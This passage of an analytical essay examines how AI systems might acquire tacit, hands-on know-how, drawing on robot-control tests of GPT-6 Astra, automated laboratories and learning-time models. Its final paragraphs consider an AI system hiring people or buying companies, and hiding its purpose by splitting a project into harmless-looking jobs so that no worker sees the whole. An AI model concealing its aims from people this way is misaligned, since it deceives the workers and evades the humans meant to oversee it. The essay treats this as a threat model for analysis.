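The sum gives only a sense of scale, because nobody knows how many hours of robot work are worth an hour of reading. Ten thousand robots folding the same towels would soon stop producing useful new data. The target may also be far too high. Physical Intelligence trained a model on data from about 104 homes, and the model could then tidy bedrooms in other homes, though often not on the first try. Goldberg himself wanted companies to use conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then collect data from the work they did for customers.

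Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot-vacuum company iRobot, thinks companies are collecting the wrong kind of data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argued that people rely heavily on touch, which video doesn't record. He described an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took several times as long as usual to pick up and strike a match, although she could still see her hands. He added that engineers had spent decades learning how to capture sound and images before neural networks learned from them, and that they have no similar tradition of capturing touch.

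Holson used to hold a similar view about some tasks. He proposed a "Robot Olympics" of everyday chores and expected that turning a key in a lock or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone, by training on more demonstrations. This counts against a strict version of Brooks's claim, but a survey of robots' abilities that winter shows that it does so only for the locks in question.

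### What robots could do before September 2026

In *Where Autonomy Works*, a February 2026 report for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain graded robots on 14 tasks performed without human control. Robots were already delivering food and inspecting underwater pipes for paying customers. Of the 11 tasks that involved handling objects, only picking items in a warehouse had reached full commercial use. Robots could do three others, including folding basic laundry, reasonably well in the laboratory, but not the remaining seven. Nobody had shown a robot doing more than parts of cooking a meal or assembling IKEA furniture.

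Rivière and Denain considered the main obstacle to be transfer, or using a skill with new objects or in new places. Physical Intelligence's robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks. Its success rate across the Olympic tasks averaged about 52 per cent. Robots from a company called DYNA folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial laundries in three months, and 99 per cent were judged acceptable, but the towels were all much alike.

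Robots were also typically three to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain thought this mattered less because a robot can work 20 hours a day, but even then it can match a person's eight-hour shift only if it is at most two and a half times slower. Speed matters less in a home, where the owner can go out while the robot works.

These robots all used either models trained on robot data or software built for the purpose. General-purpose models were still bad at controlling a robot directly. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (July 2026) had several of them control a simulated arm in a kitchen by giving numerical commands for its gripper. The best finished 5.5 per cent of the tasks, and several finished none. No model could get a humanoid robot to stand up from the floor. The models did far better when they supervised a vision-language-action model, but the vision-language-action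 model did better still without supervision.

### A general-purpose model at the controls

This changed when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The model was unusually good at 3D design, which made people wonder whether it could also control robots. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm with some paintbrushes, and by the fifth attempt it had painted a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Astra chose the gripper's positions itself, whereas earlier language models had mostly chosen a robot's next task, such as fetching a rag, and left the movements to another program.

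*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this ability so far, with more than 2,000 trials. At each turn the model received camera images and the positions of the robot's arms, and replied with a distance and an angle for each gripper to move. Ordinary control software carried out the command, and the model then received new images. The table gives the share of attempts in which the robot completed the task.

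| Test | Without demonstrations | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0: 50 two-armed tasks, simulated | Not reported | 76.0% |
| RoboDojo: 42 harder tasks, simulated | Not reported | 26.9% |
| Humanoid with fingered hands: 24 tasks, simulated | Not reported | 19.0% |
| Tasks needing exact geometry, simulated | 11.1% | 50.0% |
| Real robot: five tasks | 40% | 80% |

The first two results were the best of any system in the comparison, including models trained specifically for robots. Astra received recorded examples along with its instructions, however, so these results are not zero-shot. On the humanoid, one trained model reached 60.5 per cent, about three times Astra's rate. The test of exact geometry used familiar objects and simple goals, such as standing a book upright in a narrow slot, so the difficulty lay almost entirely in the movements. Without examples, Astra succeeded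 in 4 of 36 cases.

On the real robot, Astra put a block in a bowl five times out of five without a demonstration. It failed all five times to pick up a mango that lay beside a peach and was too long for the gripper to grasp lengthwise. Sometimes it tried to grasp it lengthwise anyway, or lowered the arm onto the peach. In another task it knocked over a whole shelf. Zhou and colleagues found that the model usually identified the right goal, but failed because it did not predict which later actions a movement would rule out.

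In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the Galbot Team, from a Chinese robotics company, had Astra control a simulated arm in ten tasks, mostly picking things up and putting them down. Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts without robot-specific help, while three models trained on robot data each succeeded in 17 or 18.

In another Galbot test, set in a simulated kitchen, a model trained on robot data completed 13 of 25 attempts at simple tasks it had practised, and Astra completed 7. On new combinations of tasks, the trained model completed 1 of 25 and Astra 14. Astra seems to have drawn on general knowledge for the new combinations, but lacked the skill that comes from repeating a movement many times.

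This lack mattered most in turning an object within one hand. Controllers trained by reinforcement learning kept a turning cylinder in the right position 77 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for Astra. With a rectangular block, Astra never lost its grip in five runs but turned the block much too slowly. To keep an object turning, some fingers have to let go and find a new hold while the others support it. Machines can evidently learn this, since the trained controllers did, but Astra had not learned it from whatever OpenAI trained it on.

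Newer models went further within weeks. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a November simulation in which language models controlled a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practiced each of ten tasks five times and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the tasks in ten new rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra, released that month, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra's successor made no errors when playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor.

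The same models did very poorly at housework. In 90 attempts, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Clothes change shape every time a gripper touches them, like the fibreglass mats that Tesla's robots couldn't handle. Rivière and Denain had described robots that could already load a dishwasher and fold laundry after training for it, so the failures show the limits of general knowledge and brief practice rather than of robots in general.

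### Learning by watching

If a machine could learn a manual skill just by watching someone, the lack of written instructions would matter much less. Cameras are cheap, and the internet already holds a vast amount of film of people working. Zhou and colleagues tested part of this idea by giving Astra different kinds of demonstration for five difficult simulated tasks. The demonstrations came from a robot doing the same task in a slightly different scene.

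| What Astra received | Success |
|---|---|
| No demonstration | 64% |
| First and last frames of the recording | 46% |
| A series of frames | 64% |
| Written steps | 78% |
| Recorded movements and a series of frames | 82% |
| Recorded movements and written steps | 82% |
| All three | 86% |

Demonstration frames alone did not help the robot succeed. In one task, it had to fetch a bowl from a drawer, but without a demonstration it chose a bowl on top of the cabinet. With the frames, it went for the right bowl, but the cabinet blocked its arm. With written steps, it approached from a direction that worked. Polanyi's point about learning by observation seems to apply here, because the frames showed what happened but didn't make clear which movements would produce it.

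Each condition had only 50 attempts, so the gain from written steps alone could be due to chance. The difference between no demonstration and all three kinds is much less likely to be due to chance. A handful of still frames is also a poor substitute for continuous video, and a model that handled video better might learn more from it. The written steps are explicit knowledge. Some of what Astra lacked was a procedure that somebody could put into words, which in Collins's terms is relational knowledge, even though the task is physical.

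On the real robot, a single demonstration of a similar task raised Astra's successes from 10 of 25 to 20 of 25. It picked up the mango in three of five attempts instead of none, and emptied a cup into a drawer every time instead of twice. In one attempt it tipped out two objects in a single pour, which the demonstration had not shown. An ordinary imitation-trained robot might need hundreds of recordings to learn one task, so a single example requires little help from someone who knows how to do it.

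Macesanu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VICTR*, did not get the same result with Astra. They tried the easiest and hardest tasks from their own tests on a real two-armed robot, giving Astra either ten demonstrations or none. With or without demonstrations, it put a square on a peg in one attempt out of five and never finished sorting a set of items. They suggest that Astra could already work out what the tasks required, so it learned little from the demonstrations, and that a record of its own failures might have been more useful. But with five attempts in each condition, they could have detected only a very large effect. Zhou and colleagues also included tasks where the right approach was not obvious, such as the mango, and there was more to learn from an example in those tasks.

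In the main experiment in *VICTR*, researchers trained a smaller vision-language-action model to use examples. While the robot worked, a second network estimated how far through the task it was. The system then found the matching moment in a recorded demonstration and showed the model what the robot had done next. On eight tasks missing from the model's training, the success rate rose from 6.2 per cent without examples to 23.8 per cent with them. (The paper's list of contributions gives 2.7 and 25.0 per cent for the same comparison.) When the system instead chose the moment that looked most similar, the rate rose to only 15 per cent. A half-wiped plate can look much like a clean one, so a learner needs to know what stage a demonstration has reached as well as what it looks like.

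All of these demonstrations included recordings of a robot's movements that somebody had to collect. Learning from film of people would be a harder test, and there is little careful evidence on it. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), a Chinese article, reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University filmed a person doing a new task and gave the video to Astra, which did the task with a robot arm on the first try. This is only one success, and people rarely post their failed attempts.

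Galbot's team had Astra turn video filmed from a person's viewpoint into simulated rooms and movements for a humanoid to copy. The robot completed one of three tasks that involved moving an apple, opening a pedal bin with its foot and dropping the apple in. In the other two, it lost the apple while lifting it, even after adjustments. With a different video, the grasp failed when a bottle was placed just a few centimetres from its true position. Astra could get the order of events and the rough position of objects from the video, but not how to grip them.

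Practice can fill some of these gaps. Berman and colleagues found that newer models were often no better than older ones at a first attempt, but improved more on later ones. In Galbot's tests, the gains did not always last. After a robot passed a carton from one hand to the other, Astra reviewed the attempt and rewrote its own instructions, which is a kind of codification, but the next attempt failed. Astra could often explain what had gone wrong without being able to correct it, much as Ryle's chess player could recite the maxims and still play badly.

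### Speed, touch and precision

Even when Astra knew what to do, it was very slow. Zhou and colleagues' RoboDojo tasks took 28 minutes each on average, more than ten times as long as specialised models needed. In Galbot's test of humanoid walking, Astra needed 250 calls to produce 30 seconds of movement, with an average wait of 39.86 seconds per call:

250 × 39.86 s ≈ 9,965 s ≈ 2 hours 46 minutes

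Berman and colleagues calculated that balancing a legged robot takes about 83 decisions a second. The models they tested made one every two and a half to five seconds, at least 200 times too slow. A real robot would have fallen over while waiting for a decision. The simulator stopped the clock during each wait, but the robot still never reached its goal in five attempts.

Engineers can avoid some of this delay. A fixed arm holding a block can wait. A model can write a program that runs on the robot and reacts quickly, and several models kept a four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds this way. A general-purpose model can also supervise a faster one. When Astra worked with a trained robot model on ten of the RoboDojo tasks, Galbot's success rate rose from 26 to 48 per cent. The trained model supplied 86 per cent of the movements, and Astra corrected the rest. The combination still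 used more than half as many tokens, the units of text and images a model processes, because Astra had to keep checking the trained model's proposals.

The tests give Brooks some support on touch. Zhou and colleagues tried Astra on five simulated tasks that depend on contact, such as plugging in a cable. It succeeded in 14 per cent of attempts with cameras alone, and in 50 per cent when it also received the forces on the gripper as numbers. Images from the touch sensors helped less, probably because Astra had seen few like them. In one case the force rose sharply while the robot was putting a bottle on a shelf, so it backed off, corrected its position and tried again. Touch therefore made a large difference to a model facing an unfamiliar task, though Physical Intelligence's robots had practised enough on a particular lock to manage without it. Astra still failed half its attempts with the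 force readings, so the lack of touch was not its only problem.

Precision may be improving fastest. According to Huxiu, Astra put a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts in September but fitted a round puzzle piece into its hole in only 2. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which compares models across many robot tests, reports that precision had not measurably improved in the year to August, but that over the next three months the leading model's odds of outscoring a fixed rival on precision tasks rose 21-fold. Playground sells evaluations of robot models, so it benefits from interest in the subject. However, GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded every time at the conveyor task in Artificial Analysis' simulation, which required a precise fit.

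Playground found that the leading model's odds of beating an older robot model had doubled every five months for two years, and every five weeks since September. Most of the recent jump came from two models released eight days apart, which is little evidence for a trend. The odds of beating an old model can also rise sharply while the robot still fails at most of what its owner wants. On the hardest tasks in one test with real robots, the best language model succeeded about one time in ten, and each success took about 30 minutes and $115 of computing, counting the failures. Playground calculates that if the recent pace lasts a year, the model will succeed nine times in ten, at about 3 minutes and $12 per success. The savings would come entirely from fewer failures, since each attempt would cost the same as it does now.

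The cause of the jump matters for the argument about tacit knowledge. If Astra's ability came from text, images and code, then recorded material already contained much of the know-how for simple manual work, and robots need less movement data than Goldberg's figure suggests. But Playground suspects that AI companies have begun training their models on robot control and that this caused the latest gains, because GPT-6.2 Astra scores far higher on robot tests than its coding ability or general intelligence would predict. Playground could not confirm this from public results. If it is right, the newest models are also learning from practice, and their progress may slow when they reach skills for which nobody has collected data.

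Roboticists disagree about the future role of large models. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Williams that a single large model could well come to handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubted that Astra would take over robotics, because it reacts slowly to sudden changes and is too big to run on the robot itself. Robots would need a smaller model on board in case the internet connection failed. Haoxiang You of Yale said Astra had shocked people in the field, but that "Currently it's not very useful."

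Shen's objections are about speed and size, which engineers can work on without discovering anything new about hands. Astra can already help by building simulations and generating training data for smaller, faster models. Galbot's trained controllers turned a cylinder in the hand far better than Astra did, and another of its trained models took about 0.08 seconds to plan each walking movement. A company could use a general-purpose model to identify the skills a robot lacks and set up the practice, then use a small model trained on many thousands of repetitions to control the movements. The company would still have to test each skill on real objects, because a simulated shirt does not crumple quite like a real one.

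## What the cases share and what a faster learner would change

GPT-6 Astra doubled its success rate on a real robot after a single demonstration, while China took more than twenty years to bring its own fighter engine into regular use. Both lacked know-how that somebody else had, so something else must explain why one learned so much faster. The table takes one example from each of the ten cases. Its labels from Collins are approximate, because most of the people who described these cases did not use his terms.

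| Case | What was missing | Collins's kind | How the learner got it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sapphire measurements in Glasgow | How to hang and grease the crystal, and when to persist | Mostly relational | Visits between laboratories | Three weeks of contact over a year |
| Soviet atomic bomb | How to make and test the parts | All three, in unknown shares | Repeating calculations and experiments | 4 years |
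| Fogbank | The importance of an impurity | None, since nobody knew it | Testing new batches | About 2 years |
| Lockheed's L-1011 | Practice lost in layoffs | Somatic and relational | Building more aircraft | Over a year |
| TSMC in Arizona | Experience of building and running such a factory | Relational and collective | Copying, training and staff from Taiwan | About 4½ years, including construction |
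| Chinese fighter engines | How to make parts that last | Mostly relational | Repeated tests, some foreign training | Over 20 years |
| Tesla's Model 3 | How to handle soft parts and clear faults | Somatic and relational | Giving some work back to people | 6 months' delay |
| Stuxnet | How one plant was built and run | Relational | Probably spying and a test copy | At least 4 years |
| Novices in a laboratory | A sound plan and practised hands | Somatic, plus explicit knowledge | Practice, videos and AI advice | 8 weeks, though few finished |
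| Robots controlled by Astra | How to grip and move objects | Mostly somatic | Demonstrations and practice | One demonstration for some tasks; others not yet |

Collins's kinds of tacit knowledge are a poor guide to how long a gap lasts. Many of the laboratory novices taught themselves cell culture, even though somatic skill sounds like the hardest kind to pass on. Foreign engineers could have explained much of what China lacked, but their employers and governments had strong reasons to stop them.

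Gaps in know-how stayed open for years when the people who knew the answer kept quiet and each test took months, but they closed quickly when one of those people was willing to show it or when a failed attempt was obvious at once.

Collective knowledge, the kind most likely to remain a barrier, plays a clear part only in the Arizona case, where American staff had to learn Taiwanese working habits. But these cases are mostly about engineering, and cases from nursing, teaching or politics would probably involve much more of it.

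### A model of learning time

A simple formula separates the delay that a faster thinker could remove from the delay it could not:

T = n(c + a)

Here T is the total time, n is the number of experimental rounds, c is the physical time each round takes, and a is the time people spend thinking between rounds. A project that needs 12 rounds, each with three months of physical work and one month of thinking, takes 48 months. A system that thought instantly would finish in 36. If its better judgement also halved the number of rounds, it would finish in 18.

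In this example, faster thinking alone would make the project at most a third faster. To finish ten times as fast as people, the system would have to succeed within 1.6 rounds.

The proportions are very different in other fields. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 proposed changes to a routine method of copying DNA in bacteria, and scientists tried eight to ten of them in each of five rounds. Each round of experiments took a day or two. If a human team had needed a week to study each set of results and plan the next round, doing that instantly would have made the project 4.5 to 8 times as fast.

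The formula is crude. Engineers often think while a furnace is running, so a faster thinker may save less time than the formula implies. But c also includes waits that have nothing to do with physics, such as a slow delivery or a machine that stands idle all weekend, and better planning could shorten those.

### Cutting the number and length of rounds

A laboratory that runs many trials at once needs fewer rounds. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), GPT-5 designed experiments for Ginkgo Bioworks' automated laboratory, and together they cut the cost of making a protein by 40 per cent. DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese article, reports that the laboratory tested more than 36,000 recipes in six rounds, or about 6,000 per round.

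Running more trials at once brings diminishing returns when each result helps to choose the next trial. Suppose a setting can take any of 1,000 values, and a test shows only whether the value tried was too high or too low. An engineer who runs k tests at once can divide the remaining range into k + 1 parts, so the number of rounds is about

n ≈ ln 1,000 / ln(k + 1)

rounded up. One test at a time takes ten rounds, nine at a time take three, and 99 at a time take two. Ten times as much testing per round therefore saves one round.

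Cost also limits how many variations can be tried. A biologist can fill thousands of tiny wells, but building 99 versions of a jet engine would be too expensive. Running many copies of one engine doesn't speed up wear, either. A hundred engines running side by side accumulate 40,000 hours of operation in 400 hours, but a fault that takes 400 hours to develop won't appear any sooner unless engineers find a way to age the parts faster.

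Simulation can rule out bad ideas before anyone tries them, provided the simulator is right about the details that matter. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tested how well a language model could simulate a laboratory. The model's answers to replayed requests from real laboratories differed from the records in 41 per cent of cases, and still did in 14 per cent when it had the raw materials to work from. This is weak evidence about simulators built on physical equations. Those can be very accurate, but engineers can build them only where someone has already worked out and measured the physics.

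Better measurement mostly reduces c, because it reveals a failure before the end of a round. Chip factories use test structures for this purpose. Better measurement can also reduce n by showing why an attempt failed. But *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, points out that an automated experiment can record only what its sensors were built to detect. A sensor for the right impurity would have saved Fogbank's makers a lot of time, but they didn't know which impurity to look for.

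### Whether language models already have tacit knowledge

A system that already had an expert's judgement would need fewer rounds from the start. Budding argues that language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. By his definition, a system tacitly knows a rule if nobody has written the rule into it, but some structure inside it corresponds to the rule and guides what it does. A system that only behaves as if it followed the rule doesn't meet this definition.

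Budding's evidence includes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's internal record of the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Berlin. The model then described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. This single edit changed its answers to related questions, as one would expect if those answers all drew on the same internal structure. Budding calls the evidence preliminary.

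However, the location of the Eiffel Tower is about as explicit as human knowledge gets, and only the way the model stores it is tacit. A model could have plenty of tacit knowledge in Davies's sense and still lack practical knowledge such as how much grease to put on a thread.

Language models can do far more than the "expert systems" of the 1980s, which programmers built by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into if-then rules. This history shows that a network can learn from examples some of what specialists failed to explain. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* goes further and concludes that no set of rules people can read could capture what the models have added. That conclusion is too strong, because the weakness of the rules people managed to write doesn't prove that a much larger set would be equally weak.

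Recent successes in mathematics are similar. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) observes that a proof checker can confirm an AI system's result, but the judgement guiding the search stays in the network's learned weights, and nobody can state it.

Collins and Thorne focus instead on collective knowledge. In their main example, physicists who study gravitational waves decided to ignore a fringe paper, relying on what they had learned by talking to one another. Collins and Thorne attribute much of the apparent progress of language models to people putting more of their discussions into writing.

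In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) asked several models to write up an impossible discovery: a detector picking up a neutron star ten times as heavy as the Sun circling a black hole of 1,000 solar masses. Only one or two models noticed that a neutron star cannot exceed about 2.5 solar masses, and none noticed that the signal's frequency would be too low for the detector. Missing tacit knowledge cannot explain the first failure, because textbooks give the mass limit. The researchers also asked for an article rather than a fact-check, and models released since may do better.

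Budding's view and that of Collins and Thorne could both be right, because she writes about how a model stores what it has learned and they write about what it never had the chance to learn.

### Choosing the next experiment

Tests of laboratory judgement are more directly relevant to the number of rounds a project needs. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested five AI agents on 20 decisions that real laboratories had faced about what to do next, giving the agents the records the laboratories had at the time. Graders used 20 to 22 criteria per task to compare each agent's answer with what the laboratory had concluded and decided.

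The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 per cent of all the criteria. The agents did much worse at making choices than at reading data, meeting 47 per cent of the criteria for identifying something but 21 per cent of those for choosing, committing or ranking. The best agent met 9 per cent of the criteria for designing experiments. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

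The models often had the facts they needed. Reilly and colleagues selected five decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task. Astra then got all five right. In one task, four of the five agents had designed the experiment the laboratory wanted but ranked it second. The sentence added to that task was "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander."

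A supervisor might make a remark like that in passing, so the missing knowledge was relational in Collins's sense. But the people who wrote the hints already knew what the laboratory had decided. Someone facing a new decision would not know which hint to give, although a model might learn a general habit of asking such questions.

The results are less certain than they look because each agent tried each task only once, and a laboratory's actual decision was not necessarily the best one. Gamow Labs, which published the test, also sells tasks of this kind to AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since September.

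AI models are quickly getting better at reading everyday laboratory results. OpenAI's BioBasicsBench consists of 100 routine tasks with real data, such as blurred images and conflicting readings. DeepTech reports that GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7 per cent of the available points, compared with 43.8 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Astra's mistakes were quite basic. When it counted bacterial colonies on a plate, it missed some and counted some empty spots, and its total was about 12 per cent too high. A student can learn to count colonies in an afternoon, so this looks more like a weakness in vision than a lack of expert judgement.

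### Laboratories that run themselves

Automated laboratories are older than language models. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes Adam, a robot from 2009 that formed, tested and revised hypotheses about genes by itself, but only within one narrow field. In 2024 the SAMPLE system engineered proteins without help, but only from a range of possibilities that people had defined. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) reports similar limits in laboratories run by language models, which can complete parts of the cycle of designing, making and testing in a limited set-up but are not general scientists that can work unsupervised.

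In November 2026 an international group published a harder test, AI Scientists' Last Exam. DeepTech reports that seven models ran 4,079 real experiments in automated laboratories, many of which involved mixing liquids to match a target colour. The organisers chose this kind of chemistry because it is cheap and gives results quickly. The experiments took 46,626 minutes of machine time, about 11 minutes each.

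The models' judgement mattered more than waiting because c was so short. In most tasks they had only 12 rounds to find a good recipe. None of the 54 runs with eight ingredients met the strict standard. GPT-5.5 scored about 91 for finding recipes in simulation but 16 in the real laboratories. There is no human score, so it is hard to say how much of this gap an experienced chemist would have avoided.

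The organisers also secretly made the equipment dispense the wrong amounts partway through some runs. The models got back to their target in 12 of these 20 runs. Gemini had been the best at finding recipes but never recovered in three attempts. Claude repeated an old recipe, got a different result and correctly concluded that something had changed. But it kept using measurements from before the change and recovered only in the last round. Kimi also noticed the inconsistency but attributed it to noise.

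Knowing when a machine is behaving oddly is a typical example of tacit knowledge, which technicians learn through experience. Claude noticed the odd behavior but mistakenly kept using data it had reason to distrust. Better reasoning might correct that mistake without more laboratory experience.

A robot that is less skilled than people can still show which of two methods works better, as long as it is about equally unskilled at both. In the DNA experiment, OpenAI and its partners also had a robot compare the standard method with one of GPT-5's early improvements. The robot produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as people did, perhaps because it lacked their skill in handling cells. But in its tests the new method did 2.13 times as well as the standard one, close to the 2.39 times in tests done by people.

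The same project shows that an expert's know-how can include unnecessary caution. After all the rounds, GPT-5's changes had made the process 79 times as efficient. Most of the gain came from a simple way of concentrating the cells. Biologists usually avoid it because they think the cells are too fragile, so someone with the usual training might not have tried it.

Automated laboratories could also collect know-how that papers leave out. According to DeepTech, the start-up Periodic Labs is using them to gather data missing from the published literature, including results from failed experiments. But the systems that reason most independently still need people to run their physical experiments, according to *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026).

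### Delay or lasting friction

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that people should ask how much extra intelligence helps with each kind of task. He listed limits on its value, including the speed of cells and machines, missing data, and laws. He expected intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time, and predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten.

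That is roughly a tenfold speed-up, far more than instant thinking would give in the 12-round example, so the rounds would also have to be fewer, shorter or run more in parallel. Amodei, whose company sells AI, thinks this is possible because much of biology's past progress came from a small number of new tools for measuring and changing cells, which more talented researchers could have found sooner. His argument depends on there being more such tools to find.

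Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought are more optimistic about speed. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), they describe AI systems first directing human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then take over and build more robots, doubling their number about once a year. If cumulative output also doubled every year, the cost of a robot would fall by almost 90 per cent in ten years at Wright's rate of 20 per cent per doubling. Real costs would probably fall more slowly, because each new design brings back some of the early difficulties, as it did for Lockheed.

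Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform the economy over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that much of an organization's knowledge is tacit and that nobody can learn it passively. Each industry, and sometimes each organization, would therefore have to learn for itself how to use AI for its more complex tasks. They compare this with electric motors, which took decades to make factories much more productive because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganize the work.

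Local learning alone would not cause a delay of decades, however, because many sites can learn at the same time. Suppose the first factory needs 12 rounds of three months, and each later one can reuse most of the results but needs three rounds of its own. The first factory takes 36 months, and the others can all finish nine months later, whether there are ten or ten thousand, provided there is enough money and equipment. The total would be much longer only if later factories could reuse very little, or if their owners waited years before starting.

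Owners, regulators, insurers and customers may well wait before allowing a machine to run a factory, even if it has all the know-how it needs. Those delays are a stronger reason to expect adoption to take decades than the difficulty of acquiring tacit knowledge.

### People as an AI's hands

Instead of learning a skill, an AI system could also get help from people who already have it, as governments and companies often do. China paid former ASML engineers to help with its lithography machine, and Raytheon brought back its retirees. In the DNA experiment, GPT-5 didn't need manual lab skills because scientists carried out its instructions and sent back the results.

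Such a system would need money and some way of making contracts, or a person or company willing to act for it. It would also need to recognise skill it lacked. This is easy if the product shows whether the work was good, as a laser does, and hard if a fault takes years to appear. People also do not reliably report what matters, as the Active Site trial showed.

For the rarest skills, such as designing nuclear weapons, there may be too few people to hire. Hiring a specialist also only moves know-how from one employer to another. Training takes time, but it can increase the number of experts quickly. If each expert trained two newcomers every two years, and the newcomers then did the same, 100 experts would become 2,700 in six years.

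AI might speed up this training. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* tested the idea on 456 people with no experience of teaching mathematics, who had to reply to pupils' mistakes. Guidance that a model drew from expert and novice replies brought them closer to the experts than guidance based on the experts' own explanations did. The method suits tutoring by text unusually well because the conversation records nearly everything the tutor does, whereas a welder's movements would be much harder to capture.

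An AI system that relies on people but does their thinking for them could also make them less skilled. Chuma and colleagues cite a study in which experienced doctors, after a few months of routine AI help, found fewer bowel growths when working without it than they had before. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the change. Even so, an AI system that depended on its helpers to notice what its cameras missed would have a reason to keep them in practice.

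Some know-how is held by a team, so hiring one member is not enough to acquire it. An AI system with enough money could hire the whole team, or buy the company and get its equipment and suppliers too. This would avoid many of the delays in the table, but governments often stop foreign buyers from acquiring companies that matter to national security, and they might well stop an AI system too.

A system that hid its purpose would find all this harder. It could divide a project into harmless-looking jobs so that no worker saw the whole, but similar secrecy hampered the Soviet biological weapons programme. If it were open about its aims, it would get better work from its staff, but they would then know enough to refuse.
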